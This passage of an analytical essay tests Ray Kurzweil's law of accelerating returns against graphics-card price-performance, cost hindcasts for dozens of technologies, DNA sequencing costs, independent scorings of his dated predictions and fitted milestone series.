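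Kurzweil's defenders can still hope that a new paradigm will return price-performance to his curve. To get there from the RX 7600 by 2030, price-performance would have to rise about 35,000-fold in seven years, doubling every five or six months. The forum post predicts a smaller improvement from 2023 to 2030, nearer 1,000-fold than the tenfold it attributes to ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil's formula gives about 260-fold for the same period, and a doubling time of two to three years gives between 5-fold and 11-fold. These figures are far enough apart to distinguish even with noisy data.

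The slowdown is also a problem for Kurzweil's mechanism. In his equations, the growth rate of price-performance rises in proportion to spending on computation. Spending has risen; Nagy and colleagues quote the investor Steve Jurvetson's observation that the cost of a chip factory was doubling every three years. If spending rises while growth slows, each dollar must be producing less progress than before, but the equations treat the return on spending as constant.

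*The Singularity Is Near* contains a second derivation that does not assume that spending grows. Kurzweil argues that the value of a network with n users is proportional to n·log n, and applies the same idea to knowledge, W, which then grows at the rate W + W·ln W. The percentage growth rate rises with W, which again produces a double exponential. This version has the same difficulty, since engineers knew much more about building computers in 2023 than in 2003, but price-performance was doubling more slowly.

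### The $1,000 brain

Kurzweil's best-known forecast from the curve was that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second around 2023. Whether it came true depends heavily on what counts as a calculation. Scientific programs usually store each number in 32 or 64 bits. Neural networks can often work with 8 bits or even 4, and a chip can do many more of these lower-precision calculations per second. Some chips can double the rate again by skipping multiplications by zero, if the zeros follow a fixed pattern.

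The figures for the first two cards in the table come from *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* and the comments under it. The third card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, went on sale in January 2025, and its row uses the launch price and advertised speeds.

| Card and kind of calculation | Peak per second | Price | Per $1,000 | Shortfall from 2 × 10^16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
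| RX 7600, 32-bit | 2.2 × 10^13 | $270 | 8.0 × 10^13 | 250 times |
| RTX 4090, 32-bit | 8.3 × 10^13 | $1,600 | 5.2 × 10^13 | 390 times |
| RTX 4090, 8-bit | 6.6 × 10^14 | $1,600 | 4.1 × 10^14 | 48 times |
| RTX 4090, 8-bit, skipping zeros | 1.3 × 10^15 | $1,600 | 8.3 × 10^14 | 24 times |
| RTX 5090, 32-bit | 1.0 × 10^14 | $1,999 | 5.2 × 10^13 | 380 times |
| RTX 5090, 4-bit, skipping zeros | 3.4 × 10^15 | $1,999 | 1.7 × 10^15 | 12 times |

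At 32 bits, the newer Nvidia card offers almost exactly as much computing for the money as the RTX 4090, which came out more than two years earlier. Its best figure is twice the RTX 4090's because it uses half as many bits. The most powerful cards are seldom the best value, which is why the cheap RX 7600 offers more for the money than either at 32 bits.

Several smaller choices also affect the score. Kurzweil's chart uses constant dollars, and $1,000 in 2000 was worth nearly $1,800 in 2023, so adjusting for inflation reduces the shortfall. But manufacturers count a multiplication followed by an addition as two calculations, while Kurzweil counts only one for each signal across a connection in the brain. Correcting for this roughly cancels the inflation adjustment. Peak speeds also overstate performance, because in practice a chip often has to wait for data from memory, and the price of a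 graphics card leaves out the rest of the computer needed to run it.

The most generous reading relies on Kurzweil's assumption that neural-network calculations would be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. Dividing his forecast by 100 turns it into 2 × 10^14 conventional calculations per second, and the RX 7600 reaches 40 per cent of that. On this reading he was wrong by little more than one doubling. But the RTX 4090 does 8-bit calculations only 8 to 16 times as fast as 32-bit ones, so dividing by 100 assumes a larger saving than the hardware delivered. Kurzweil had in mind partly analog circuits modelled on the brain, and these cards are digital. Counting the low-precision calculations that a buyer could get in 2023 is fairer, and by that measure the forecast was too high by a factor of 24 to 48.

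The estimate of the brain's computing power is uncertain too. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil reduced it to 10^16 calculations per second for a simulation that reproduces what each region of the brain does, and gave 10^19 for one that includes the detailed behaviour of every neuron and connection. He kept the date of 2023 for the lower figure. One commenter on the forum thinks his rate of 200 calculations per second for each connection is at least ten times too high. If the target were 10^15, the RTX 4090 would come within 20 per cent of it when running at 8 bits and skipping zeros.

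Kurzweil's claim that such errors would move the date by only a few years holds on his own curve, where going from 10^16 to 10^19 calculations per second takes less than nine years. With a doubling time of two to three years, the same increase takes 20 to 30 years, so his claim about errors in the brain estimate depends on his curve being right. At that slower rate, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second between 2031 and 2036 at 8-bit precision, and between about 2039 and 2047 at 32-bit precision.

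## Cost trends in dozens of other technologies

If Kurzweil's law applies to all technology, it should also hold for products that weren't chosen for how quickly they improved. Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute collected cost records for dozens of products, from transistors to beer, and they and others have used these records to run hindcasts.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

In the general form of Moore's law, the cost of one unit of a technology falls exponentially with time as C = C0·exp(−at), where C0 is the starting cost and a is the annual rate. If a is 0.10, the cost halves about every seven years. The rate can differ between technologies but stays constant for each one, whereas Kurzweil's law requires a to rise.

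Wright's law comes from the engineer Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft production. Under this law, cost falls as a power of cumulative production, Z, the total number of units ever made: C = C0·(Z/Z0)^(−b). Each doubling of Z cuts the cost by the same percentage. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Lafond, Bailey and colleagues estimate b at 0.38 for solar panels, so each doubling cuts their cost by 23 per cent. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing.

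The choice between the laws matters for policy. If Wright's law describes cause and effect, a government that buys solar panels early makes later panels cheaper, whereas under Moore's law its purchases make no difference to the cost. But past costs rarely show which law is right. If cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate r, then Z = Z0·exp(rt) and Wright's law becomes C = C0·exp(−brt), which is Moore's law with a = br. Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979. For solar panels, r is 0.318 and b is 0.380, so br is 0.121, the same as the measured value of a.

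Irregular production does not help much, because cumulative production smooths out good and bad years. Lafond and colleagues derive a formula which implies that if annual production grows by 10 per cent on average and its growth rate typically varies by 10 percentage points, the growth rate of cumulative production varies by only about two points.

Wright's law also implies a condition under which Kurzweil's second feedback loop, in which cheaper technology attracts more money, would produce acceleration. Suppose that every 1 per cent fall in cost raises annual sales by s per cent. Then dZ/dt = k·Z^(bs), where k is a constant, which has the same form as the growth equations in the first section. Cumulative production grows exponentially if bs = 1 and hyperbolically if bs is larger, while its percentage growth slows if bs is smaller. With b at 0.38, progress accelerates only if s is above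 2.6. If buyers respond less strongly to lower prices, the loop can still exist without accelerating progress.

### Hindcasts on 62 technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six rules on 62 technologies, using every record they could find that met a few basic conditions. The records span 10 to 39 years, and the technologies include chemicals, computer hardware and energy. For each technology, the researchers ran hindcasts from many past dates. They measured errors on a logarithmic scale, so a forecast of twice the true cost counts the same as a forecast of half the true cost.

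Besides Moore's and Wright's laws, Nagy and colleagues tested a version of Wright's law with a one-year delay, a rule based on annual production (economies of scale), and two combinations. One combination, proposed by Nordhaus, merged Moore's law with Wright's. It fitted past data well, but with so few data points, its extra parameter mostly captured noise. Its forecasting errors were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison.

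Wright's law made the best forecasts, and Moore's was close behind. The errors of Moore's law grew faster with time, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance. The choice of technology affected the errors about ten times as much as the choice of rule, and the easiest technologies to forecast included beer, refined sugar and aluminium. Uncertainty grew quickly as forecasts looked further ahead. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11.

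Lafond and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 51 technologies and gave Wright's law a large advantage by using actual future production, which a real forecaster would have to guess. Wright's law still did only slightly better than Moore's law, mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. They also cite the engineer Christopher Magee and colleagues, who found that costs fell exponentially even in fields where experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially. This counts against Wright's law as a causal explanation, although patents are an indirect measure of experience.

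Solar costs may eventually show whether Moore's law or Wright's law forecasts better. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, calculate that solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036 if they kept spreading at the present rate, so their growth must slow before then. Solar electricity would cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 under Moore's law, but $12 to $15 under Wright's law because production would no longer grow as fast. The uncertainty in each forecast is larger than this gap, so solar costs alone may not show which law is more accurate even by 2050.

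### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of a Moore's-law forecast should be. They modeled the logarithm of cost as the random walk described earlier and called its average yearly change the drift. Each year's change starts from the previous year's cost, including any shock, so shocks accumulate and costs are not pulled back to a fixed trend line.

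The forecast starts from the latest cost and applies the average past change to each year ahead. It can be wrong because of future shocks and because the past average may differ from the true drift. If K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, m is the number of past yearly changes and h is the number of years ahead, the variance of the error is K²(h + h²/m). The h²/m term comes from the uncertain drift and matters more in longer forecasts.

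We can use their figures for solar panels to forecast the price in 2023 from the price in 2013, which was $0.82 per watt. The drift was −0.10 a year, K was 0.15, and they had 33 yearly changes. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Ten years of drift add up to −1.0, so the median forecast is 0.82 × exp(−1.0), or $0.30.
2. The variance is 0.15² × (10 + 100/33), or 0.29, so the standard deviation is 0.54.
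3. Two standard deviations correspond to a factor of about 3 in either direction, which gives a 95 per cent band of roughly $0.10 to $0.89.

This band is too narrow, because a year of unusually slow or fast progress tends to be followed by another like it. When Farmer and Lafond ignored this correlation, the formula predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones. With their correction, the band for 2023 widens to between $0.07 and $1.29.

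Baumgärtner and Farmer put the cost of a solar module in 2023 at $0.26 per watt in 2020 dollars, or about $0.23 in 2013 dollars. The median forecast was therefore quite accurate, and much better than assuming no change. But the forecast could hardly have failed, because prices could have risen by half and stayed inside its band. For 2030, Farmer and Lafond gave a 5 per cent chance that panels would cost more than in 2013.

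They tested the method on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from only five past yearly changes. The errors, scaled by each technology's volatility, had nearly the distribution the model predicted. They chose the strength of the correlation to match these same errors, but a single adjustment that works at twenty horizons is still good evidence for the model. Other tests have gone less well. A 2021 comparison covering six energy technologies, cited in the review by Tsai and colleagues, found that both expert judgement and methods based on Moore's and Wright's laws tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred.

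### Different rates, and little sign of acceleration

The table shows how widely rates of improvement varied in Farmer and Lafond's data.

| Technology | Years of data | Average yearly change in log cost | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −0.84 | 10 months |
| Hard disk drives | 20 | −0.58 | 1.2 years |
| Transistors | 38 | −0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Solar panels | 34 | −0.10 | 7 years |
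| Polystyrene | 26 | −0.06 | 12 years |
| Aluminium | 40 | −0.02 | over 30 years |
| Crude oil | 23 | +0.01 | no significant fall |
| Nuclear electricity | 20 | +0.13 | cost rose |

Only five of the 53 technologies improved faster than about 12 per cent a year. Four were kinds of electronic hardware, and the fifth was DNA sequencing. Kurzweil's doubling times of a year or two are therefore typical of a small group of technologies.

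Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, because their costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. This was reasonable for a study of how to forecast improving technologies, but a test of a universal law of progress has to include all 66. Even the full set is probably too favourable to such a law. Lafond and colleagues warn of a strong sample bias in their closely related data, which came from published studies of falling costs. Many of the records are for chemicals and come from one book published in 1972.

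If progress were generally accelerating, forecasts based on past rates would be too pessimistic, and increasingly so at longer horizons. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast. Forecasts also improved when they used up to 16 past changes instead of four, by about as much as expected if each technology improved at a constant rate. If rates had been changing quickly, the older data would have been misleading.

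These tests could still have missed an acceleration as gradual as Kurzweil's, in which the growth rate rises by about 1.2 per cent a year. If the decline in solar costs sped up this slowly, the cost after 20 years would be only about 30 per cent below a forecast based on the previous five years, while the typical error of such a forecast is more than a factor of four. The faster-than-exponential growth in information technology described in the previous section appeared in records that mostly went back to the nineteenth century, and few other technologies have records that long. The hindcasts therefore support steady rates that differ between technologies, and they rule out a common rate and a rapid general acceleration, but not a slow acceleration.

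### Coal power and aircraft speed

Some technologies have stalled after improving for decades. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, reconstructed the cost of electricity from American coal plants between 1882 and 2006. The cost fell by 90 per cent from 1902 to 1970 and then rose. A forecaster in 1970 who extended the earlier trend to 2006 would have predicted about a fifth of the actual cost.

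McNerney and colleagues also explain why costs stopped falling. More than half of the earlier fall came from better efficiency, the share of the coal's energy that a plant turns into electricity. Efficiency rose from under 3 per cent in the earliest plants to between 32 and 34 per cent by the 1960s, then stopped rising. Thermodynamics limits a typical modern design to about 46 per cent, and losses in the boiler, turbine and other equipment reduce that to about 32 per cent. Construction costs roughly doubled between 1970 and 1987, partly because new laws required pollution controls. The price of coal went up and down with no long-term trend, so it set a minimum cost for electricity, even from better plants.

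A cost made up of several parts eventually depends on the part that isn't improving. Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour for wind power, because turbine costs have fallen by about 4 per cent a year but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen. They forecast no such floor for solar, because the other costs of a solar plant have fallen about as fast as panel costs.

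Solar power was still only catching up with coal on price more than forty years after coal stopped getting cheaper. Nagy and colleagues put coal-fired electricity at about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, and Farmer and Lafond report a record low bid of 6 cents for a solar plant in Dubai in 2014. Kurzweil could reply that solar is the paradigm that succeeds coal, but his law sets no limit on how long a successor can take to catch up.

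Aircraft speed leveled off even more sharply. The official speed record rose from 127 miles per hour in 1913 to 2,070 in 1965, doubling about every 13 years. At that rate it would have reached about 55,000 miles per hour by 2026. The jet record is still 2,193 miles per hour, set by an SR-71 in 1976. Rocket engines offered a new paradigm, and the X-15 rocket plane flew at 4,520 miles per hour in 1967, but no crewed, powered aircraft has gone faster since. Air resistance and heating made more speed expensive, and most airline passengers preferred cheap tickets.

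Kurzweil's defenders could exclude both cases by limiting the law to information technologies. The narrower law is more plausible, but it no longer covers technological progress in general, and it needs a definition of "information technology" that does not depend on how fast something improves.

### The falling price of a genome

DNA sequencing, which reads the order of the chemical units in DNA, is the best case for extending Kurzweil's law beyond computers. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he wrote that the cost of reading one unit, or base pair, had fallen from about ten dollars in 1990 to a couple of cents in 2004. At that rate, the cost halved about every 1.6 years. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has published the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome at the centres it funds, from 2001 onward. The table uses these figures, unadjusted for inflation.

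| Period | Cost per genome | Average halving time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95 million to $7.1 million | 1.6 years |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million to $7,700 | 5 months |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,700 to $525 | 2.7 years |

Sequencing costs began to fall faster in early 2008, when the centres switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. Over the whole period, costs fell about 180,000-fold; at Kurzweil's earlier rate, they would have fallen about 10,000-fold. A change of paradigm caused the faster decline, as he would expect.

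But the halving time did not keep shrinking, and after 2011 costs fell more slowly than they had before the new machines arrived. One company, Illumina, made most of the machines during these years, so weak competition may have kept prices up. The record looks like one large jump between two periods of ordinary exponential progress rather than the gradual acceleration in Kurzweil's formula.

Forecasts made before or after the jump would have been badly wrong. Extending the 2001–2007 trend to May 2022 gives about $14,500 per genome, 28 times the actual cost, while extending the 2007–2011 trend gives a hundredth of a cent.

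Farmer and Lafond's random walk model accounts for this with a wide forecast range. Their sequencing data end in October 2013, and with their values for drift and volatility, the median forecast for 2021 is about $6 in 2013 dollars. NHGRI's figure for August 2021 was $562, or about $480 in 2013 dollars, which is 80 times the median forecast. The difference is still only about one standard deviation, because the 95 per cent band runs from a fifth of a cent to about $19,000. The outcome is therefore consistent with the model, but a band that wide is of little use to anyone planning a laboratory.

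Smaller jumps seem to be common in electronics. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used 1.74 million records of electronic components from distributors' catalogues to track the best available values of features such as memory speed. They counted a year as an advance if the best value improved by at least 26 per cent. Across 29 features, 78 per cent of the episodes of advance lasted a single year. In three-year windows that began with an advance, the first year accounted for an average of 79 per cent of the improvement, but this figure is bound to be high because every window starts with a large gain.

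M'Hamdi and Jeong then tried to forecast advances in 204 features, testing their models only on later data. Adding information about the range of products on sale and competition between manufacturers did not make the forecasts more accurate than using only the history of the best values. So an industry's average rate of progress can be fairly predictable even when researchers cannot tell which year will bring the next jump.

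## Kurzweil's dated predictions, scored

Kurzweil is better known for forecasts about products and habits than for price curves. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, including how people would write, phone and drive. Estimates of his success rate range from 7 to 94 per cent.

### From a hardware trend to a product

One of these forecasts was that by 2009 people would dictate most text to a computer. Kurzweil's hardware trend supports only the first step, that an affordable computer would by then be fast enough to recognise continuous speech. Programmers would also have to make the software accurate, a company would have to sell it at a price people would pay, employers would have to accept staff talking at their desks, and users would have to prefer talking to typing. Someone who was 80 per cent sure of each of these five steps, assuming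 the earlier ones had happened, should have been only 33 per cent sure of the forecast. Driverless cars also need regulators' approval.

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) concedes that nobody can predict which project, company or technical standard will win, though he says price-performance is predictable. He also limits the law of accelerating returns to information technologies, because computing or sending a bit takes almost no material. He excludes the number of blades on a razor, for example. But a habit such as dictation isn't a measure of price-performance either, so the law alone can't predict when people will adopt it.

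His chess forecast had a firmer basis. In a book written in the 1980s, Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the world champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. He had extrapolated from the ratings of chess programs, which were rising by about 45 points a year. Ratings measure how well a program plays, so they reflect both hardware and software, and the forecast didn't require customers to buy anything. The ratings were rising in a straight line, so the forecast's success doesn't depend on acceleration.

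Because of these extra steps, a product can arrive late without refuting the price trend, or on time without doing much to confirm it. The 2009 forecast that comes closest to a direct test is that a $1,000 computer would perform about a trillion calculations per second. Kurzweil marks this correct, citing a graphics card that cost about $500 and had a peak speed of 0.9 trillion, with another $500 for the rest of the machine. That is fair if peak speed is the measure. His price formula gives 0.6 trillion for 2009, but a constant doubling time from 2000 onwards gives 0.44 trillion, so the success cannot distinguish accelerating growth from ordinary exponential growth.

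### Six scorings

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven forecasts for 2009 that seemed to be wrong. According to John Rennie's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010), Kurzweil replied that the book contained 108 forecasts, and that 102 were correct or would be within a few years. By October, Kurzweil was counting 147 forecasts in the same book. He rated 115 of them correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. His success rate for the same book and year fell from 94 to 86 per cent, counting the "essentially correct" forecasts as successes.

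In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong divided Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements, which nine outside volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. Most of the volunteers covered only part of the list. They rated 42 per cent true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false. A separate group, recruited through the website Youtopia, was harsher, rating 30 per cent true or weakly true and 57 per cent false or weakly false.

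In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 from the same book. Thirty-four volunteers took part, and 24 graded every statement. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the result as 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 10 per cent undecided, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false. These are percentages of votes, so they don't show how many forecasts the group judged true. If we average the votes on each statement, only three of the 105 are closest to "true". That count is probably too harsh, because an average moves towards the middle when raters disagree.

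The lowest score, 7 per cent, comes from a software engineer who in 2022 graded 59 forecasts from Wikipedia's list, with target dates from 1985 to 2019. He left out forecasts too vague to grade, read the rest literally, and passed only the four that were true in every part. His sample includes many of the weaker forecasts for 2019 and relies on Wikipedia's summaries of what Kurzweil wrote, so his score and Kurzweil's 86 per cent are based on different sets of statements.

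| Scoring | Forecasts | Raters | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | Himself | Correct, or expected within a few years | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | Himself | Correct, or expected within a few years | 86% |
| Armstrong, 2013 | 172 for 2009 | 9 volunteers | True or weakly true | 42% |
| Youtopia, 2013 | 172 for 2009 | Website volunteers | True or weakly true | 30% |
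| Armstrong, 2020 | 105 for 2019 | 34 volunteers | True or weakly true | 24% |
| Software engineer, 2022 | 59 for 1985–2019 | One | Every part true as written | 7% |

The score also depends on how a grader divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong listed these as two statements. One of his volunteers marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half marks for predicting that local roads would mostly stay the same. A grader who treated the passage as one forecast would have given him no credit.

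The forecasts are also far from independent. Those about lighter laptops, disappearing cables and wireless internet access all depend on the spread of portable electronics, so 127 successes out of 147 are weaker evidence than the same record on unrelated subjects would be.

### A hit, a miss and a matter of wording

**Telephone communication is primarily wireless.** This forecast was a clear hit under any of the grading rules. Mobile users outnumbered fixed-line users worldwide by 2002. In 2009, about 67 per cent of the world's people used mobile phones and 18 per cent used fixed lines, according to the International Telecommunication Union figures that Kurzweil cites.

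**The majority of text is created by dictation.** This prediction was clearly wrong, since people still typed nearly everything in 2009. Kurzweil concedes that dictation did not account for most text, but he grades the forecast "partially correct" because a dictation app for the iPhone became popular in December 2009. A strict grader would call it false, and a volunteer using a five-point scale might choose "weakly false".

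**Three-dimensional chips are commonly used.** The grade depends on what "commonly" means. Kurzweil marks the forecast correct because most image sensors and microscopic mechanical devices were by then made with stacked layers. Rennie calls such chips a niche product, citing a 2008 market survey which projected that even in 2015 they would make up about 25 per cent of the memory market and 6 per cent of the rest. Kurzweil quotes a similar 6 per cent projection in his own defence, so the two hardly disagree about the facts. Kurzweil is right if "commonly" means that a buyer can easily find such a chip, but wrong if it means that a typical new chip is three-dimensional. The forecast also mentions a transition away from single-layer chips, which suggests the second meaning but doesn't require it.

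### Elastic wording

Rennie's main criticism is that many of the forecasts have so many loopholes that they are almost unfalsifiable, and that the clear successes often lack originality. Kurzweil's grading contains several examples of the first problem. He forecast that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counts gadgets carried in pockets as evidence, including gadgets in a travel jacket with 18 pockets. He also forecast that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He counts the printer on a desk toward the dozen, and adds that chips with several processors will soon push the total past twelve.

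Kurzweil reads other forecasts very literally. He counts his forecast of displays built into eyeglasses as correct because a few existed, and points out that he never said they would be common. Either reading is defensible if a grader applies it throughout, but Kurzweil tends to choose whichever one makes the forecast true.

Kurzweil answers that his critics pick out his few failures, misread what he wrote, and don't know what is already on sale. He adds that the book's forecasts were for decades, so being a year or two late hardly matters when his opponents had expected him to be wrong by decades or centuries. The complaint about selection is a fair one to make about Anissimov's list of seven, but Armstrong's volunteers graded Kurzweil's whole list and still arrived at half of his figure or less. Some of them may well have been unaware of new products. An organiser could check this by showing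 raters Kurzweil's evidence and asking them to grade again.

A margin of a few years is also reasonable, provided the forecaster states it beforehand. Kurzweil predicted that the top supercomputer of 2009 would perform 20 petaflops, or 20 million billion calculations per second. IBM's Roadrunner reached just over one, but Kurzweil graded the forecast "essentially correct" because IBM was building a 20-petaflop machine for 2012. A three-year delay is a small, measurable error in a hardware forecast. But no curve shows how quickly people are taking up a habit such as dictation, so "a few years late" could mean almost anything there. In an interview with Fortune (2017), Kurzweil repeated the 86 per cent figure but, when asked for a failed forecast, named self-driving cars by 2009.

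### What a forecaster without the law would have said

We can't tell from any of the six percentages whether Kurzweil did better than someone who had never heard of accelerating returns would have. Armstrong told his raters in 2020 to ignore how trivial a statement was, and the statement they judged most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue in 2019.

We can imagine a rival forecaster in 1999 who assumed that products already spreading would keep spreading and that nothing else would change. They would have expected more laptops, more mobile phones and more internet access in schools, where 51 per cent of American classrooms were already connected in 1998. They would have ruled out driverless cars, widespread dictation and phones that translate speech as people talk. On the 2009 list, this forecaster might match most of Kurzweil's clear successes and avoid many of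 his failures.

Rennie makes a similar point about Kurzweil's most praised forecast. Kurzweil predicted in his 1990 book that portable computers would connect people to worldwide networks of information. The French were already using almost three million Minitel terminals in 1987 to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers, and about 40 American online services had 750,000 customers. About two million people had internet access in 1990, and 124 million had it by 2000. A forecaster could have seen the demand without a law of history, though it was harder to predict that internet access would spread so far.

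Armstrong argues that even a 30 per cent success rate is far better than chance, because these were not yes-or-no questions. That is true if chance means picking statements at random, but almost anyone who follows technology could do better than that. One commenter on his post suggests asking non-experts in advance which of a forecaster's predictions they believe, then comparing the results. This test would be unfair to the forecaster in one respect, because thinking of a good prediction is harder than agreeing with it. The most informative predictions would be the ones the non-experts didn't believe.

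Kurzweil's best cases of this kind are in software. Another commenter noted in 2020 that speech recognition, live captions and translation apps good enough for ordinary conversation had arrived only in the past few years, and that the methods of 1999 gave little reason to expect them. The widespread use of neural networks, which Kurzweil also predicted for 2019, would have seemed just as unlikely. The simple rule would have missed all of these. But Kurzweil also expected computers to be made mainly of carbon nanotubes by 2019, and Armstrong's volunteers unanimously rejected five of his forecasts about virtual reality and simulated presence.

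Some of his defenders say he is right about what will happen but about ten years early. Others think events take twice as long as he expects. If he is always ten years early, most of his forecasts for 2019 should be true by 2029. If events take twice as long, those forecasts will not come true until about 2039, and his longer-range forecasts will be later still. His accuracy fell from 42 per cent for 2009 to 24 per cent for 2019, which suggests that his errors grow the further ahead he predicts, although the statements and most of the raters were different.

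### The forecasts for 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil predicts that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges conversing with it in writing will be unable to tell it from a person. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor staked $20,000 on this, with the money going to a foundation the winner chooses. Under their published rules, three judges each interview the computer and three humans, spending two hours with each. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median ranking for humanness must equal or beat that of at least two of the three humans.

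If no computer has passed by the end of 2029, Kapor wins. Kurzweil accepts this, but says that a pass in 2033 would still make his vision of the future "essentially correct". The bet is therefore stricter than his own standard. Even a win for Kurzweil would not fully confirm his reasoning, because he expected researchers to build such a machine by first reverse-engineering the human brain, and a computer could pass without that.

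Kurzweil predicts the Singularity for 2045. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second by the mid-2040s, and the world to spend about $10^12 a year on computing. Together these would add 10^35 calculations per second each year, a billion times his estimate for all human brains, which assumes ten billion people at 10^16 each. This part of the forecast can be checked against price records and sales figures. The most generous figure for a graphics card in 2025 was 1.7 × 10^15 calculations per second for $1,000, so price-performance would have to double about every seven months for twenty years. With a doubling time of two to three years, it would not reach 10^26 until the 2090s at the earliest. Spending ten times as much would make up for only three or four of the 36 doublings required.

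Price records can't settle the other part of the forecast, that human capability will be profoundly transformed. Kurzweil kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), which left a little over three years on the first as of October 2026. But the new book describes the Singularity as people merging with AI and gaining millions of times the computing power of their own brains. If all ten billion people gained a millionfold, the total would be a million times today's human capacity, a thousandth of what the 2005 definition requires. Anyone grading the forecast in 2045 will have to choose between the two definitions.

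## Lists of milestones that seem to come faster and faster

Kurzweil also supports his law with a chart that covers the whole history of life. It plots a milestone series, a dated list of major events, on two logarithmic scales. The horizontal axis gives the age of each event, and the vertical axis gives the number of years until the next one. In one version, plants colonised the land 430 million years ago and the first mammals appeared 220 million years later. The printing press came 539 years ago and the industrial revolution 314 years after that. In both cases the gap is a little over half the age of the earlier event. The ratio is similar across the chart, so the points lie close to a straight line and the gaps shrink towards zero towards the present.

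### Where the events come from

Kurzweil expected critics to say that he had picked events to suit his theory, so in *The Singularity Is Near* he plotted 15 lists of key events together. They all fell near the same line. But the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis had already collected 12 of these lists, including Carl Sagan's cosmic calendar and one from Encyclopaedia Britannica, and two of the others are Modis's own.

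Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, pooled 302 dates from the 12 outside lists and one of his own. He sorted them into time bins that widen further back in time, choosing the widths so that each bin held one cluster of dates. He took the peak of each cluster as a "canonical" milestone, which gave him 28 milestones. The first is the Big Bang, and the last, dated to 1995, combines the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome. Kurzweil used the same series for another of his charts.

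Merging the lists averages out some individual errors, but the lists often disagree widely. Their dates for the control of fire range from 230,000 to 1.3 million years ago. Modis supplied some of the dates himself, and he acknowledges that the other 12 lists influenced his own. Of those 12, only Sagan's covers the twentieth century, and it puts the whole century into a single entry, so the most recent milestones rest almost entirely on Modis's judgement. Because the bins widen steadily into the past, taking one milestone from each produces dates that are fairly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Evenly spaced dates give a straight line on Kurzweil's chart whatever the events are.

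The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a separate series at about the same time. His 20 "phase transitions" run from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018) reports that Panov and Modis did not know of each other's work and that their original reference lists shared no sources. Panov relied mostly on Russian scientists. His events also differ from Modis's, especially between 400 million and 150,000 years ago.

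### Two nearly identical hyperbolas

Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run history at HSE University in Moscow, divided one by each gap in both series to get a rate in milestones per year, as Panov had done. He then fitted the curve y = C/(t* − t)^β to each series, where y is the rate, t is the date, and t* is the date at which the rate becomes infinite. If β is 1, the curve is a simple hyperbola.

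He found C = 2.05, β = 1.003 and t* = 2029 for the Modis–Kurzweil series, and C = 1.89, β = 1.01 and t* = 2027 for Panov's. R² was about 0.999 for both. With C near 2 and β near 1, each gap is about half the time remaining until t*.

Korotayev criticises Kurzweil for calling this pattern exponential. The disagreement is partly about whether to measure growth against the number of milestones or against calendar time. If each gap is 47 per cent of the one before, as in Modis's exponential fit, the rate grows exponentially with the number of milestones. But the gaps add up to a finite total, like the halving intervals in Bess's calculation, so the chart, read literally, supports hyperbolic growth in calendar time, the type of curve that Kurzweil rejected for computing.

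The singularity dates are less certain than their close agreement suggests. Panov's method gave 2004 for his series, 23 years before Korotayev's date for the same events. Modis's exponential fit puts the end of his series at about 2020, not 2029.

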